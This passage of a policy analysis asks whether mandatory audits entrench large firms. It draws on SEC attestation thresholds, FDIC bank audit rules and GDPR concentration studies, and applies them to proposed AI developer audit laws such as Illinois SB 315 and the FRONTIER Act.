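However, managers may undervalue the attestation. Part of the benefit goes to other companies, because investors become more confident in the whole market, and some managers would rather avoid the scrutiny even if shareholders would gain from it. People who have dealt with attestations view them more favorably than one would expect from the purchase figures. In a survey by Lewis and White (2023), cited by GAO, 14 biotechnology executives reported that attestation had improved internal controls and the reliability of accounts, with a smaller effect on raising capital. Representatives of two credit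 rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary attestation would increase their confidence in a company's accounts, and a third said that it might not affect the rating.

### The 2026 proposal

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed requiring the attestation only from companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed reports for at least 60 months. About 81 percent of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt, and they account for 6.5 percent of total public float. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies, nearly 60 percent of those now subject to the requirement, would no longer need the attestation. All three commissioners published statements in support (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*).

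This was still a proposal at the end of October 2026. Shortly afterward, the SEC finalized a different rule on small entities, which raises the size limit below which investment advisers count as small (Almazora 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*). That rule does not change who needs an attestation.

The SEC argues in part that its definition of a large company is out of date. It set the threshold at $700 million of public float in 2005 and has not raised it since, although share prices have risen.

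| | Float needed to count as large | Share of companies | Share of total float |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $700 million | about 18% | nearly 95% |
| 2024, current rules | $700 million | 35.4% | 98.8% |
| 2024, proposed rules | $2 billion | 19.2% | 93.5% |

The proposed threshold would restore roughly the proportions of 2005. That is a good reason to update the definition, but it doesn't justify exempting every company below the threshold from attestation, because in 2005 companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million needed attestation too.

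The SEC also expects lower costs to persuade more companies to go public and stay public. In 2004, 6,996 companies filed on domestic forms, but twenty years later only 5,976 did. But Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in new listings, and the SEC acknowledges that studies disagree. It also says that exempt companies would still need an ordinary financial audit and a management assessment of their controls, and that analysts and large investors watch the newly exempt companies more closely than the smallest ones.

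The SEC concedes that investors would lose something, since controls could become less effective, accounts less reliable and capital more expensive. It also warns that much of the research on attestation dates from the requirement's first years, when its costs and benefits may both have been greater. It estimates that the whole package, which also cuts other disclosures, would save companies about $1.87 billion a year, and it puts the costs at only $73,960. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs, because the cost figure includes only extra compliance work and not any harm to investors, for which the SEC says it lacks data.

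The proposal would help medium-sized companies most. According to the SEC, today's smallest companies would face stronger competition, because many larger rivals would have the same lighter requirements. Companies with a public float above $2 billion would face heavier requirements than everyone else, and some might keep their float below that threshold, as others did at $75 million. The SEC also sees a risk of concentration among auditors, because the largest audit firms would have less attestation work and could use their spare staff to take clients from smaller firms.

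### Large companies that would become exempt

The 60-month test would exempt some very large companies because they are new to the stock market. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, listed several in a letter to the SEC. GE Vernova, an energy equipment company spun off from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion, about 75,000 employees and revenue of around $38 billion. GE HealthCare has a float of $34 billion, and Reddit $21 billion. All of them already obtain the attestation but would not need it again until they had filed reports for five years.

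Georgiev supports simpler categories but argues that these companies don't need an easier start. Several were mature businesses inside public companies long before they listed separately, so splitting a company in two would restart the grace period. He proposes that companies already classed as large keep that status, and that large spin-offs get a much shorter grace period.

The SEC could meet this objection without changing the $2 billion threshold. It estimates that keeping the current 12-month test would leave 1,234 companies in the large class instead of 1,146, so the longer period accounts for only 88 of the exemptions. Its proposal also asked whether the very largest newcomers need five years. The same problem could arise in AI, where a company can become very large within a few years of its founding.

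Georgiev also objects to the SEC's use of total float. If exempt companies account for only 6.5 percent of it, an investor who owns a little of every company has most of their money in companies with an attestation, but that doesn't protect someone who has put their savings into one exempt company. Georgiev argues that securities law requires each company to disclose what matters to its own investors, so the SEC shouldn't judge the exemption by the share of the whole market that remains covered.

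Senators who oppose the proposal argue that companies stay private because raising money privately has become easy and carries few disclosure duties, so weakening the rules for public companies will not bring them to the stock market. They want the SEC to withdraw the proposal and strengthen the rules for private fundraising. That would add duties for private companies, narrowing the gap with public ones, and some of the cost would fall on young companies that have so far avoided Section 404 altogether.

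## Evidence from bank audits and privacy law

A public company can escape Section 404 by leaving the stock market, but an American bank can't escape a very similar rule that way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) requires every insured bank above a certain size to have an outside auditor attest to its internal controls, even if the bank has no public shareholders. A bank that wants to avoid the audit has to stay small, which usually means lending less. Banks are therefore a closer parallel than other companies to AI developers subject to a computing threshold.

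Congress ordered the bank rule in a 1991 banking law. Dahl and Jenson (2016), in *The Reach and Effectiveness of FDICIA*, note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later imposed similar provisions.

### How the bank threshold moved

Congress let the FDIC set the asset threshold at which the duties begin, with a minimum of $150 million. The FDIC chose $500 million in 1993. *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements Amendments to Part 363* (2005) raised the threshold for the internal control audit to $1 billion, and *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* (2025) raised it to $5 billion, starting in January 2026. The table uses the FDIC's approximate counts.

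| | Threshold | Banks covered | Share of banks | Share of industry assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $500 million | 1,000 of 14,000 | 7% | 75% |
| 2005, before the change | $500 million | 1,150 of 8,900 | 13% | 90% |
| 2005, after the change | $1 billion | 600 of 8,900 | 7% | 86% |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 1,024 of 4,496 | 23% | 95% |
| 2026 | $5 billion | 297 of 4,496 | 7% | 89% |

Each increase in the threshold brought the rule back to about 7 percent of banks, after inflation and mergers had spread it more widely. The latest increase, to $5 billion, goes far beyond inflation. The FDIC calculates that prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so a $1 billion threshold set in 2005 would be less than $2 billion today. The FDIC defended $5 billion by citing the share of banks and assets that the rule would still cover. Because banking has become much more concentrated, the FDIC can exempt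 93 percent of banks and still have audits covering most bank assets.

The audit rule probably did not cause much of that concentration. The number of banks fell by about 9,500 between 1993 and 2024, but only about 1,000 banks were large enough to need the audit when it began, so most of the banks that disappeared had probably never been subject to it.

The 2025 rule also raised the threshold for an ordinary audit of financial statements from $500 million to $1 billion, which exempted 778 banks. In March 2025, about 52 percent of the banks that federal rules did not require to have this audit still got one, though some state laws require it. By comparison, at most 7 percent of exempt public companies bought an attestation of their controls. Small institutions seem to value a basic audit far more often than the additional opinion on controls.

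More than 100 people and organizations commented on the proposal, most of them community banks that supported it. ICBA, which represents community banks, wanted a $10 billion threshold for the internal control audit. CBIZ, an accounting firm, objected that failures of small and mid-sized banks had helped make the 1991 law necessary, and that the change could encourage small banks to cut back their controls. Both had a financial stake in the outcome. The FDIC refused to go above $5 billion because supervisors rely on banks' reported figures to judge whether a bank has enough capital. It also tied the threshold to inflation, with adjustments normally every two years, so that rising prices alone don't make banks subject to the audit.

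### Banks that slowed down near the threshold

In their working paper *Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth*, Vijayaraghavan and Wu (2021) tested whether banks grow more slowly to avoid a compulsory audit of their financial statements. They used 32,339 annual observations from 2000 to 2010 of banks with assets between $100 million and $1.5 billion. They compared banks with $400 million to $600 million in assets with the rest of the sample, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for conditions in each state and year.

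Banks near the $500 million threshold grew 0.53 percentage points a year more slowly than the others. That is a large slowdown relative to the sample's average growth of 1.3 percent a year, but a bank with $450 million in assets would add only about $2.4 million less in a year. The banks near the threshold cut both their lending and the deposits they took.

The slowdown was greater where a few banks held most of the local deposits. Banks near the threshold in those markets grew 0.87 points more slowly. Vijayaraghavan and Wu think such banks give up less by turning away profitable loans. This is discouraging for competition, because banks held back the most in the markets where another growing lender would do the most good.

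A bank's growth also tended to follow that of its neighbors, rising by 0.15 percent the year after other banks in the same metropolitan area grew 1 percent faster. One explanation Vijayaraghavan and Wu consider is that the threshold gives rival banks a credible reason to limit their lending, which keeps all of them more profitable. If so, a size threshold can weaken competition even among companies that never pay for the audit.

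Banks that paid high interest on their debt did not slow down. An audit may be worth its cost to them because it reassures lenders. This supports the argument that verification can help a lesser-known company, at least when its investors are wary.

The study can't separate the cost of the financial-statement audit from that of the internal control audit, because both requirements began at the same threshold until 2005. The group near the threshold also includes banks with up to $600 million in assets, some of which already needed the audit. The researchers dropped every observation with growth above 10 percent to remove mergers, but this also removed the fastest-growing banks, which were the most likely to challenge larger ones.

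### What happened to banks released from the audit

Altamuro and Beatty studied the audit's effects in *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?* (2009). They compared changes at banks subject to the requirement with changes at two groups that were not, American banks with less than $500 million in assets and foreign banks. According to the abstract, the requirement made banks' provisions for bad loans more valid, their earnings more persistent, and their cash flows easier to predict. Banks also became less likely to report earnings that just beat a benchmark, which can be a sign of manipulation. However, Dahl and Jenson report that critics have questioned the methods of research showing that audits under the 1991 law limited banks' accounting discretion.

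In a study of 1,138 banks, Jin, Kanagaretnam and colleagues found that those subject to the audit requirement had less volatile earnings before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and were less likely to fail during it. Covered banks were larger by definition, so something else about large banks could explain part of the difference. Later studies also found more signs of risk and a higher chance of failure among banks that the 2005 change exempted.

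Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, dispute part of that interpretation. Government examiners visit every American bank, whether or not it has an auditor, and can use an auditor's work to decide what to check themselves. Using confidential examination records from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the researchers compared banks with $500 million to $1 billion in assets, which the 2005 change exempted from the internal control audit, with smaller banks that had never been required to have one.

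After the change, examiners' targeted visits, which often concern controls, became 10.34 days longer at the released banks relative to the others. The released banks also reported about 3 percent more nonaccrual loans, which are loans on which a bank has stopped counting unpaid interest as income. Classifying a loan this way takes some judgment, and the increase appeared mostly while targeted examinations were under way. The amount of loans with late payments, which can be identified without judgment, did not change significantly.

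If the banks had started lending carelessly, late payments should have risen too. More likely, examiners pressed the banks to acknowledge problems that auditors had let pass. Examiners also gave the released banks worse ratings for asset quality and management, but not for liquidity or exposure to interest rates. Stricter reporting therefore probably accounts for some of the deterioration that earlier studies blamed on the missing audit. It explains the higher failure rate less well, because relabeling a loan doesn't by itself make a bank fail.

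The crisis began soon after the 2005 change and could have affected the released banks differently from others. Gopalan and colleagues found similar results when they compared the released banks with larger banks that still needed the audit, which makes that less likely to explain the results. The journal version, *Reliance on External Assurance in Regulatory Monitoring* (2024), adds that the released banks set money aside for bad loans sooner, and again finds no sign of worse operations.

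The exemption saved banks money partly by giving government examiners more work. The examiners' judgments became stricter, but the researchers can't tell whether they became more accurate. A small AI developer exempted from an audit would have no comparable examiner unless a government created one, so the exemption could leave the developer unchecked.

Some evidence on stronger auditing comes from *Economic consequences of mandatory auditor reporting to bank supervisors*, which compares EU countries' rules on when auditors must report to bank supervisors. The reporting duties made banks less risky and reduced their problem loans, but also reduced their profits and later lending growth. Some of the lost lending was risky and supervisors would want to discourage it, so not all of the loss harmed the public.

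### Market shares after the EU's privacy law

The bank studies measure growth, risk and reporting, but not who gained customers. Researchers measured something close to that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies collect, share and use the personal data of people in the EU. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Companies must keep records of how they use data and review their own procedures, but most don't need an outsider's opinion on them, so the GDPR is not a disclosure verification law.

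The GDPR is useful here because it imposed compliance costs on digital companies of nearly every size. The economist Jiménez Hernández notes in a presentation that the law has no minimum size threshold. The maximum fine rises with size, however, because regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its global revenue.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studies the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor measurement and social media tools. When someone opens a web page, their browser also contacts these vendors' domains, so researchers can see which vendors the site uses. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded each site's vendors.

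| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | back to earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

A market can become more concentrated even if its largest company loses customers. Suppose one vendor has 500 of the 1,000 contracts in a market and ten small vendors have 50 each. Websites then cancel 150 contracts, leaving the large vendor with 470 and each small one with 38. The large vendor has lost 6 percent of its contracts, but its market share has risen from 50 to 55 percent because the small vendors lost 24 percent of theirs. The sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration, rises by about 18 percent.

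In the actual market, most of the increase came from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. Peukert and colleagues (2022), whom Johnson and colleagues cite, also found that the GDPR increased concentration and that Google played a dominant role, using data from the viewpoint of an American user. The journal version of Johnson and colleagues' study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same 15 percent and 17 percent changes. The researchers could not observe prices, so it's unclear whether Google and Facebook could charge websites more.

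The recovery by the end of 2018 suggests that a compliance shock need not entrench anyone for long, but it has other possible explanations. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, and that growth may have hidden a lasting loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, so they put more trust in the one-week results. Regulators also enforced the law weakly at first and did not fine a website over this kind of tracking until December 2020, so some sites may have gone back to their old vendors.

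If weak enforcement caused the recovery, the recovery is weak evidence about the effects of an audit duty. Privacy compliance has many parts and is hard to observe from outside, but a regulator can see at once whether a company has filed an audit report. The lasting increase in concentration among advertising vendors fits the weak-enforcement explanation, because regulators scrutinized that category most closely. But that increase was much smaller than the initial one, and the data end after seven months of enforcement.

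### The GDPR's effect on production costs

A company can use much less of an input without its total costs rising much. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. It compares companies that operated only in the EU with similar companies in the same industry that operated only in the United States, before and after the GDPR took effect.

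Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computation than the comparison with American companies predicted. To estimate how much the law had raised the cost of data, the researchers modeled how companies combine data and computation. They found that the two are poor substitutes. If data becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to computation, companies reduce the data they use per unit of computation by only about 3 to 4 percent. From the changes in use, the researchers inferred that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by an average of 22 percent.

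Data accounts for about 23 percent of what companies spend on data and computation, so making it 22 percent more expensive would raise that spending by roughly 5 percent at an average company. Allowing for differences among companies lowers the estimate to 3.9 percent. Because data and computation are a small part of most companies' spending, total production costs rose by only 0.62 percent in software, 0.16 percent in other services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. A software company with €10 million in annual costs would pay about €62,000 more. Across all EU companies in the industries studied, the added cost was €18.1 billion a year.

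These figures cover only variable costs, not fixed ones such as most of a data protection officer's salary. They therefore can't show that the GDPR's fixed costs were small, and fixed costs are the most likely to reduce the number of competitors. The sample also excludes multinational companies. Even the variable cost was somewhat regressive, since the cost of data rose less for companies with more employees.

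Other researchers, including Frey and Presidente (2024), whom Demirer and colleagues cite, have studied profits and sales. Profits depend on fixed costs as well as variable ones, and on any business a company takes from weakened rivals. Small companies' profits could therefore fall sharply even if their variable costs barely changed.

### Which of these effects an audit would share

The GDPR could favor large companies by adding paperwork, reducing the data available to firms, or leading customers to move to familiar vendors for safety. The paperwork effect would apply fully to an AI audit requirement. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates of compliance costs ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large organizations. The larger figure is about forty times the smaller, so the cost is regressive if the large organizations are more than forty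 times the size of the others. The estimates come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough.

Paperwork probably explains little of the sudden rise in concentration among web vendors. Three-quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within two days of the enforcement deadline, too fast for compliance bills to have driven vendors out of business. Slower damage could appear elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues cite several studies, including Janssen and co-authors (2021), as finding that the GDPR encouraged apps to leave the market and discouraged the development of new ones. Fixed compliance costs could have this effect, but so could losing the data that apps needed to earn advertising revenue. An app's exit also weakens competition much less if hardly anyone used it. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the GDPR coincided with lower venture capital investment in EU technology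 firms. That decline might eventually matter more than the loss of existing apps.

An AI audit requirement would mostly avoid the loss of data that the GDPR caused. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration increased mainly among vendors that use personal data, such as the identifiers that let advertisers follow people between websites. The GDPR made it riskier for websites to share that data. A developer that passes an AI audit can keep using the same chips, data and models, though showing them to the auditor may use some of its resources.

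The shift to familiar vendors is harder to judge. A website that shares its visitors' data can get into legal trouble because of a vendor, so it has a reason to choose one that seems likely to comply. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration did not depend on whether websites asked visitors for consent, so the shift seems to come from websites' decisions rather than from visitors refusing to share data with unknown companies. An AI audit law could have the same effect if it made customers responsible for their supplier's failures, or the opposite effect if clean audit reports made small developers more credible.

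Exempting small developers could still leave them at a disadvantage. The GDPR evidence concerns a nearly uniform duty, under which small vendors had to comply but could not easily prove that they did. Under scaled duties, a small developer would avoid the paperwork but have no report to show. If customers came to expect a report, some would choose a large, audited developer to be safe. The exempt developer could buy an audit, but it would then pay the cost that the exemption was supposed to spare it.

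## Which AI developers must be audited and which companies backed the rules

Illinois requires outside audits of some AI developers, a bill in Congress would do so nationally, and six companies have voluntarily promised to hire auditors. Each arrangement draws the line between large and small developers differently, and whether audits could protect large developers from competition depends mainly on where that line is.

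### What the states require

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an outside auditor each year from January 1, 2028. The term covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, including that of affiliates such as a parent company. A start-up controlled by a large company must therefore include its parent's revenue, but a start-up in which that company holds only a minority stake, without control, does not. The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *IL SB0315* (2026).

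The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or confirm how much computing power the company has. This is closer to an auditor's attestation in finance than to a check of particular figures.

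The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but probably slow the audit. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. The state agency and the attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy.

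A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These limits are the same for every large developer, so the penalty is as regressive as a fixed audit fee. Large developers also pay a "pro rata" share of the state's administrative costs, but the law does not define what the share is proportional to. If every developer pays an equal share, this charge is also regressive, unlike the fee that funds the PCAOB, which rises with a company's market value.

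Frontier developers with less revenue don't need an audit. They must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the law's general penalties apply only to large developers, so a small one that reports late faces little risk of a fine.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Lawfare, but they rely on disclosure. Neither requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that EU rules cover smaller models because their computing thresholds are lower than American ones, and that regulators can also designate a model below those thresholds if it poses a systemic risk.

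Two California bills from 2025 covered those who audit or certify AI. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. In their 2025 versions, neither bill required developers to buy an audit. Such rules could still affect what small developers pay. Common standards let auditors reuse their methods, which could lower prices, but registration adds a cost that auditors may pass on.

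### The FRONTIER Act, tier by tier

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its duties increase across three tiers of companies, all of which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
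|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A company in the lowest tier must publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any risk assessments. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These duties resemble those in Illinois, but the penalties are far heavier. Any frontier developer that breaches these duties, whatever its revenue, could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

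Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire a third party every year to check whether they followed it. They must register with the Commerce Department and send the government summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In its registration, a privately held developer must list every owner with a stake of at least 5 percent, but a publicly traded one only has to list owners with at least 50 percent. The Illinois law has the same rule on owners.

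For developers in the very large tier, a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) must also assess whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, not merely whether the developer followed its own framework. The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are enough. The government can see the unredacted report and order extra assessments at any time. The requirement takes effect no earlier than one year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on a client.

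The bill's $50 million revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. A company with revenue of $2 million, $10 million and $45 million in three successive years crosses it with a total of $57 million, even though it never earned $50 million in one year. Averaged per year, the thresholds for the large tier are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending, and those for the very large tier are about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

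A three-year total is harder to manipulate than public float, which the SEC measures on a single day. A developer can postpone a contract to stay under the revenue threshold, but only for as long as the delay lasts, and the income then counts for three years. Spending leaves more room for judgment because the company decides which salaries and computing bills count as AI development.

An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), classified companies by their revenue in the preceding calendar year and had no spending test. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. Some descriptions of the draft mention only the $500 million threshold.

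The July bill removed the lower revenue threshold, so a company with no sales can now have reporting duties. It also greatly lowered the revenue needed to count as large and added a spending test that excludes companies for which AI is a sideline. The draft had combined the compliance audit and the assessment of adequacy in a single review by a licensed IVO. The July bill separated them and reserved the more demanding work for the largest companies.

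Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, a developer that crosses an audit threshold after the requirement takes effect has 90 days to comply. Emerging growth companies, by contrast, can have up to five years before their first attestation.

The Commerce Department would have to review the bill's thresholds at least every two years and could raise them. This guards against inflation bringing ever smaller companies under the rules, as happened with the audit rule for banks. The department could not lower the thresholds, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

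If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit requirement might never take effect as written. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but that any law has to survive a possible veto from an administration that favors light regulation.

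### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord has no size threshold because it binds only its signers.

The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

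A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review. Even so, the accord may give its six signers an advantage under a later law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the commitments into binding regulation. By the time such regulation took effect, the signers would have auditors who know their systems and staff who know how to prepare for an audit, so complying would take them less new work than it would take a company starting from nothing.

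### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

In 2026, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation that included severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party checks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The critique argues that the plan reads like a list of duties, but that some can't work until others are in place.

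OpenAI has not always supported such rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual outside audits for developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Meta also opposed it. Anthropic concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would also have created liability and required developers to be able to shut models down, so the companies that opposed it may not have objected to the audits. But a company that saw regulation mainly as a way to exclude smaller rivals would have had some reason to support the bill.

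Anthropic, the maker of Claude, proposed more specific audit requirements in its June *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). They would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of a law's enactment, these developers would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report.

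Several parts of this proposal would be inconvenient for a large developer. Government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. A common industry fund could pay evaluators instead of the company under review. Penalties would grow with global revenue, and compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic presented some of these as options for lawmakers, so endorsing them in a policy paper commits it to less than supporting a bill that contained them.

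The various thresholds can give opposite answers for the same company. Consider four invented developers:

- A young laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $80 million over three years and $60 million in the last one. It spent $2 billion on AI development over the three years, $1.2 billion of it in the last.
- A challenger has trained a model of the same size. It earned $900 million from AI over three years, including $600 million in the last, and spent $4 billion, half of it in the last year.
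- A retail chain with $40 billion in annual revenue, almost none of it from AI, has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It spent $600 million on AI over three years.
- A start-up has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, spent $150 million and earned $30 million.

| Developer | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young laboratory | No audit | Annual audit | Independent evaluation |
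| Challenger | Annual audit | Annual audit | Independent evaluation |
| Retail chain | Annual audit | Reports only | Not covered |
| Start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All three rules require a check of the challenger, and none requires one of the start-up. They differ on the young laboratory because Illinois counts only revenue, while the other two also count spending.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

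The waiting period would mostly preserve the leading company's head start. Suppose the leader builds a powerful model in January and a rival matches it in May. With a three-month wait, the leader can use its model for research from April and the rival from August, so the leader is still four months ahead. Its lead would shrink only against companies that the rule does not cover or that ignore it.

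### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, which Stigler thought was the usual outcome. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to a safety bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

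Many venture-backed companies could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but far fewer could afford one of 10^26. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the smaller run costs about $14 million and the larger about $140 million. A rule whose only threshold was 10^25 operations would fit Sacks's description.

If the October bill kept the revenue and spending conditions of Anthropic's June proposal, the objection is much weaker. A start-up could cross the computing threshold many times over and remain exempt until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion. Start-ups could still "eventually" be covered, because the cost of competing at the frontier has been rising and Anthropic's proposal adjusts only the revenue figure for inflation.

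Sacks also asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One good reason is that a company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that don't, so even one that sincerely wants a slower pace may wait for a rule that binds everyone. The question is harder to answer for audits, because an audit burdens a company much less than a pause does, and a developer that believes in audits can buy one without waiting for Congress. The companies partly answered it by signing the accord, though they had decided on little beyond hiring someone.

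Some of the suspicion comes from supporters of regulation. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that the race among a few unregulated companies is dangerous, and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

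According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the later proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The September support is evidence against the version of the regulatory capture argument in which Anthropic wants rules that would hurt OpenAI, but it is consistent with the version in which the leading companies share an interest in rules that would hurt all the developers behind them.

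### The case made by start-ups and open-model developers

Amodei has written that Anthropic tries to limit collateral damage by exempting smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models, citing SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. Lawfare argues that policymakers should look at what companies actually experience. The laws' texts suggest some ways an exempt company could still bear costs.

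A company has to find out whether it is exempt, which takes legal advice about affiliates, revenue and how to count computing power. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to repeat part of this work every month as it approached a threshold. Investors also look several years ahead. If the company succeeds, it will cross the threshold, so the expected cost of future audits lowers its value today. That reduction is probably small for a company expected to spend billions of dollars. It would matter more if investors feared delays or a forced halt to training, which could cost far more than the audit.

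Developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a further worry. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act count the computing power used in the original training run together with any later training that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adapts it with another 10^23, one two-thousandth as many. On a broad reading, the company has trained a frontier model because the combined total is above the threshold, while on a narrow reading only the original developer has.

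Under the broad reading, the company would have to file reports in both systems. It would need an audit only if it was also large, so the audit rules threaten few companies that only adapt open models. The daily federal penalties for small frontier developers are a more realistic concern. Lawmakers could remove that concern by counting only the computing power a company uses itself, but a developer could then avoid the rules by splitting one training run between two companies.

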